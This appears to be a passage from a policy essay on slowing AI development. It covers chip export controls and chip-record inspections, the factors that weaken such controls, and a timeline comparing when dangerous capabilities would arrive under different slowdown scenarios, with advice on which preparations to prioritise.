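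Giving up half its compute would also set a lab back only six months when compute grows fourfold a year. ChinaTalk concludes that restricting American labs would shrink their lead over China but probably not eliminate it. That supports a slowdown of months. Lifland's "many years" would need an agreement with China. The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040: Plan A* proposes that the two countries pause together for a couple of years, according to Semafor's *A new plan emerges for AI apocalypse avoidance*.

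### Chip supply as a means of control

Only a few companies make the machines, wafers and memory essential to AI chips. This concentration makes chips scarce, but it also gives a few governments a way to control AI, because they could limit who gets new chips or require buyers to report where the chips are. They can't control ideas this way, because researchers can carry them in their heads.

A shortage of chips makes it easier to require inspections. A buyer who has waited a year for chips will probably accept inspections to get them, and the seller has other customers if the buyer refuses. Governments could also use the inspection records to check compliance with an international agreement, because each side could count the other's chips.

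Amodei wants to restrict China's access to advanced chips and chipmaking equipment, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*. His second essay supports three bills on the subject: MATCH, AI Overwatch and Chip Security. Wiblin thinks majorities in both parties probably support stronger export controls and action against smuggling.

Several things weaken this control:

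- **Existing chips.** Export controls affect new sales, but companies already own millions of chips.
- **Smuggling and theft.** Buyers can get chips through other countries. A government that steals a model's weights gets the result of a training run without needing the chips to train it.
- **Better methods.** If algorithms improve 3.5-fold a year, as Whitfill and colleagues estimate, then after two years a developer needs only a twelfth of the compute to get the same result. A fixed limit on compute becomes steadily less strict.
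- **Hidden use.** A satellite can find a data center but can't tell whether its chips are training a new model or answering customers' questions. The New Indian Express contrasts this with Cold War limits on missiles, which satellites could count.

Controls may also give a rival no reason to slow down. The New Indian Express describes a mathematical model of a two-country race by researchers at KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute. In one version, the leader pauses and the country behind speeds up to overtake it. The follower stops if it comes to believe that a catastrophe would do more damage, but not if it has fewer chips. The model leaves out a great deal, but it suggests that sharing evidence of danger with China may matter as much as keeping chips from it.

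### Three cases

The table shows when a dangerous capability would arrive if a limit halved the pace of AI progress from the date it started to bind:

| Arrival at today's pace | If limits bind from mid-2027 | If limits bind from early 2030 | If limits never bind in time |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2027 | Mid-2028 | End of 2027 | End of 2027 |
| End of 2029 | Mid-2032 | End of 2029 | End of 2029 |
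| End of 2032 | Mid-2038 | End of 2035 | End of 2032 |

#### Limits bind before 2028

This would probably take a deliberate slowdown or an unusually severe shortage, since the leading labs can still take chips from other users.

If a dangerous capability arrived in mid-2028 instead of at the end of 2027, the first EU duties would be in force and countries might have agreed on a UN framework. Congress would have had time to pass at least a narrow law, and companies could have made their models harder to steal. A treaty with inspections would almost certainly not be ready, and neither would alignment research that needs several more years.

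If a capability arrived in 2032 instead of 2029, governments would have far more time to negotiate inspections, test them and correct mistakes. Safety researchers would have more than the extra year or two that Amodei asks for, though perhaps still less than Lifland thinks they need.

#### Limits bind around 2030

The slowdown would begin after the deadlines for the laws and talks now under way, so it would give them no extra time. Anyone worried about AI in 2028 or 2029 would have to work as if there were no slowdown.

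Extra time would most help projects that take a decade, such as negotiating a treaty that rival countries trust, training enough government experts, and researching how people can oversee systems that far exceed their understanding. Three more years between 2032 and 2035 could be very valuable for this work, but only if AI hadn't already caused a disaster.

#### Limits do not bind in time

If a superhuman AI researcher arrives in 2027, as Lifland and colleagues expect, there is time only for work that takes months. Companies could improve security, give more evaluators access and adopt longer waiting periods. Congress might require incident reporting or create an emergency shutdown power. The first EU duties would begin only at the end of that year.

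Alignment researchers would have to rely mostly on methods they have now or could develop within a year with AI's help. Governments could still slow AI by law or agreement, but they would have to act before completing the usual hearings, drafts and negotiations.

#### What to do first

Planners who don't know which of the three cases will happen should start with work that can be finished soon and would help in all of them. Protecting model weights is a strong candidate, because a theft could undo both a company's safeguards and a country's lead. Independent evaluation and incident reporting also qualify, because a government needs to know what AI systems are doing whether or not it plans to slow AI development.

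Fist and Khan reach a similar conclusion in *Should we "pace" AI self-improvement?*, although they are unsure that a slowdown would be worth its downsides. They want the United States to prepare for one now and decide later. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues look for steps that would have few downsides if the danger turns out to be small and that don't put careful labs or countries at a disadvantage. Their list includes developing technology to verify agreements and giving the government more insight into automated AI research.

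Planners should not automatically postpone projects with long lead times. Suppose a planner thinks there is a 50% chance of having at least two years. A two-year project is then only half as likely to be ready in time as one that takes a few months, so it deserves the same money only if it would do at least twice as much good. A working system for checking compliance with an international agreement could easily meet that standard.

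Keeping records of chips is especially urgent because the world's stock is growing so fast. If the stock grows 2.5-fold a year and governments start recording every new chip now, recorded chips will make up about 60% of the total after one year and 84% after two. If governments wait until 2028, the amount of unrecorded computing power that companies own will more than double.
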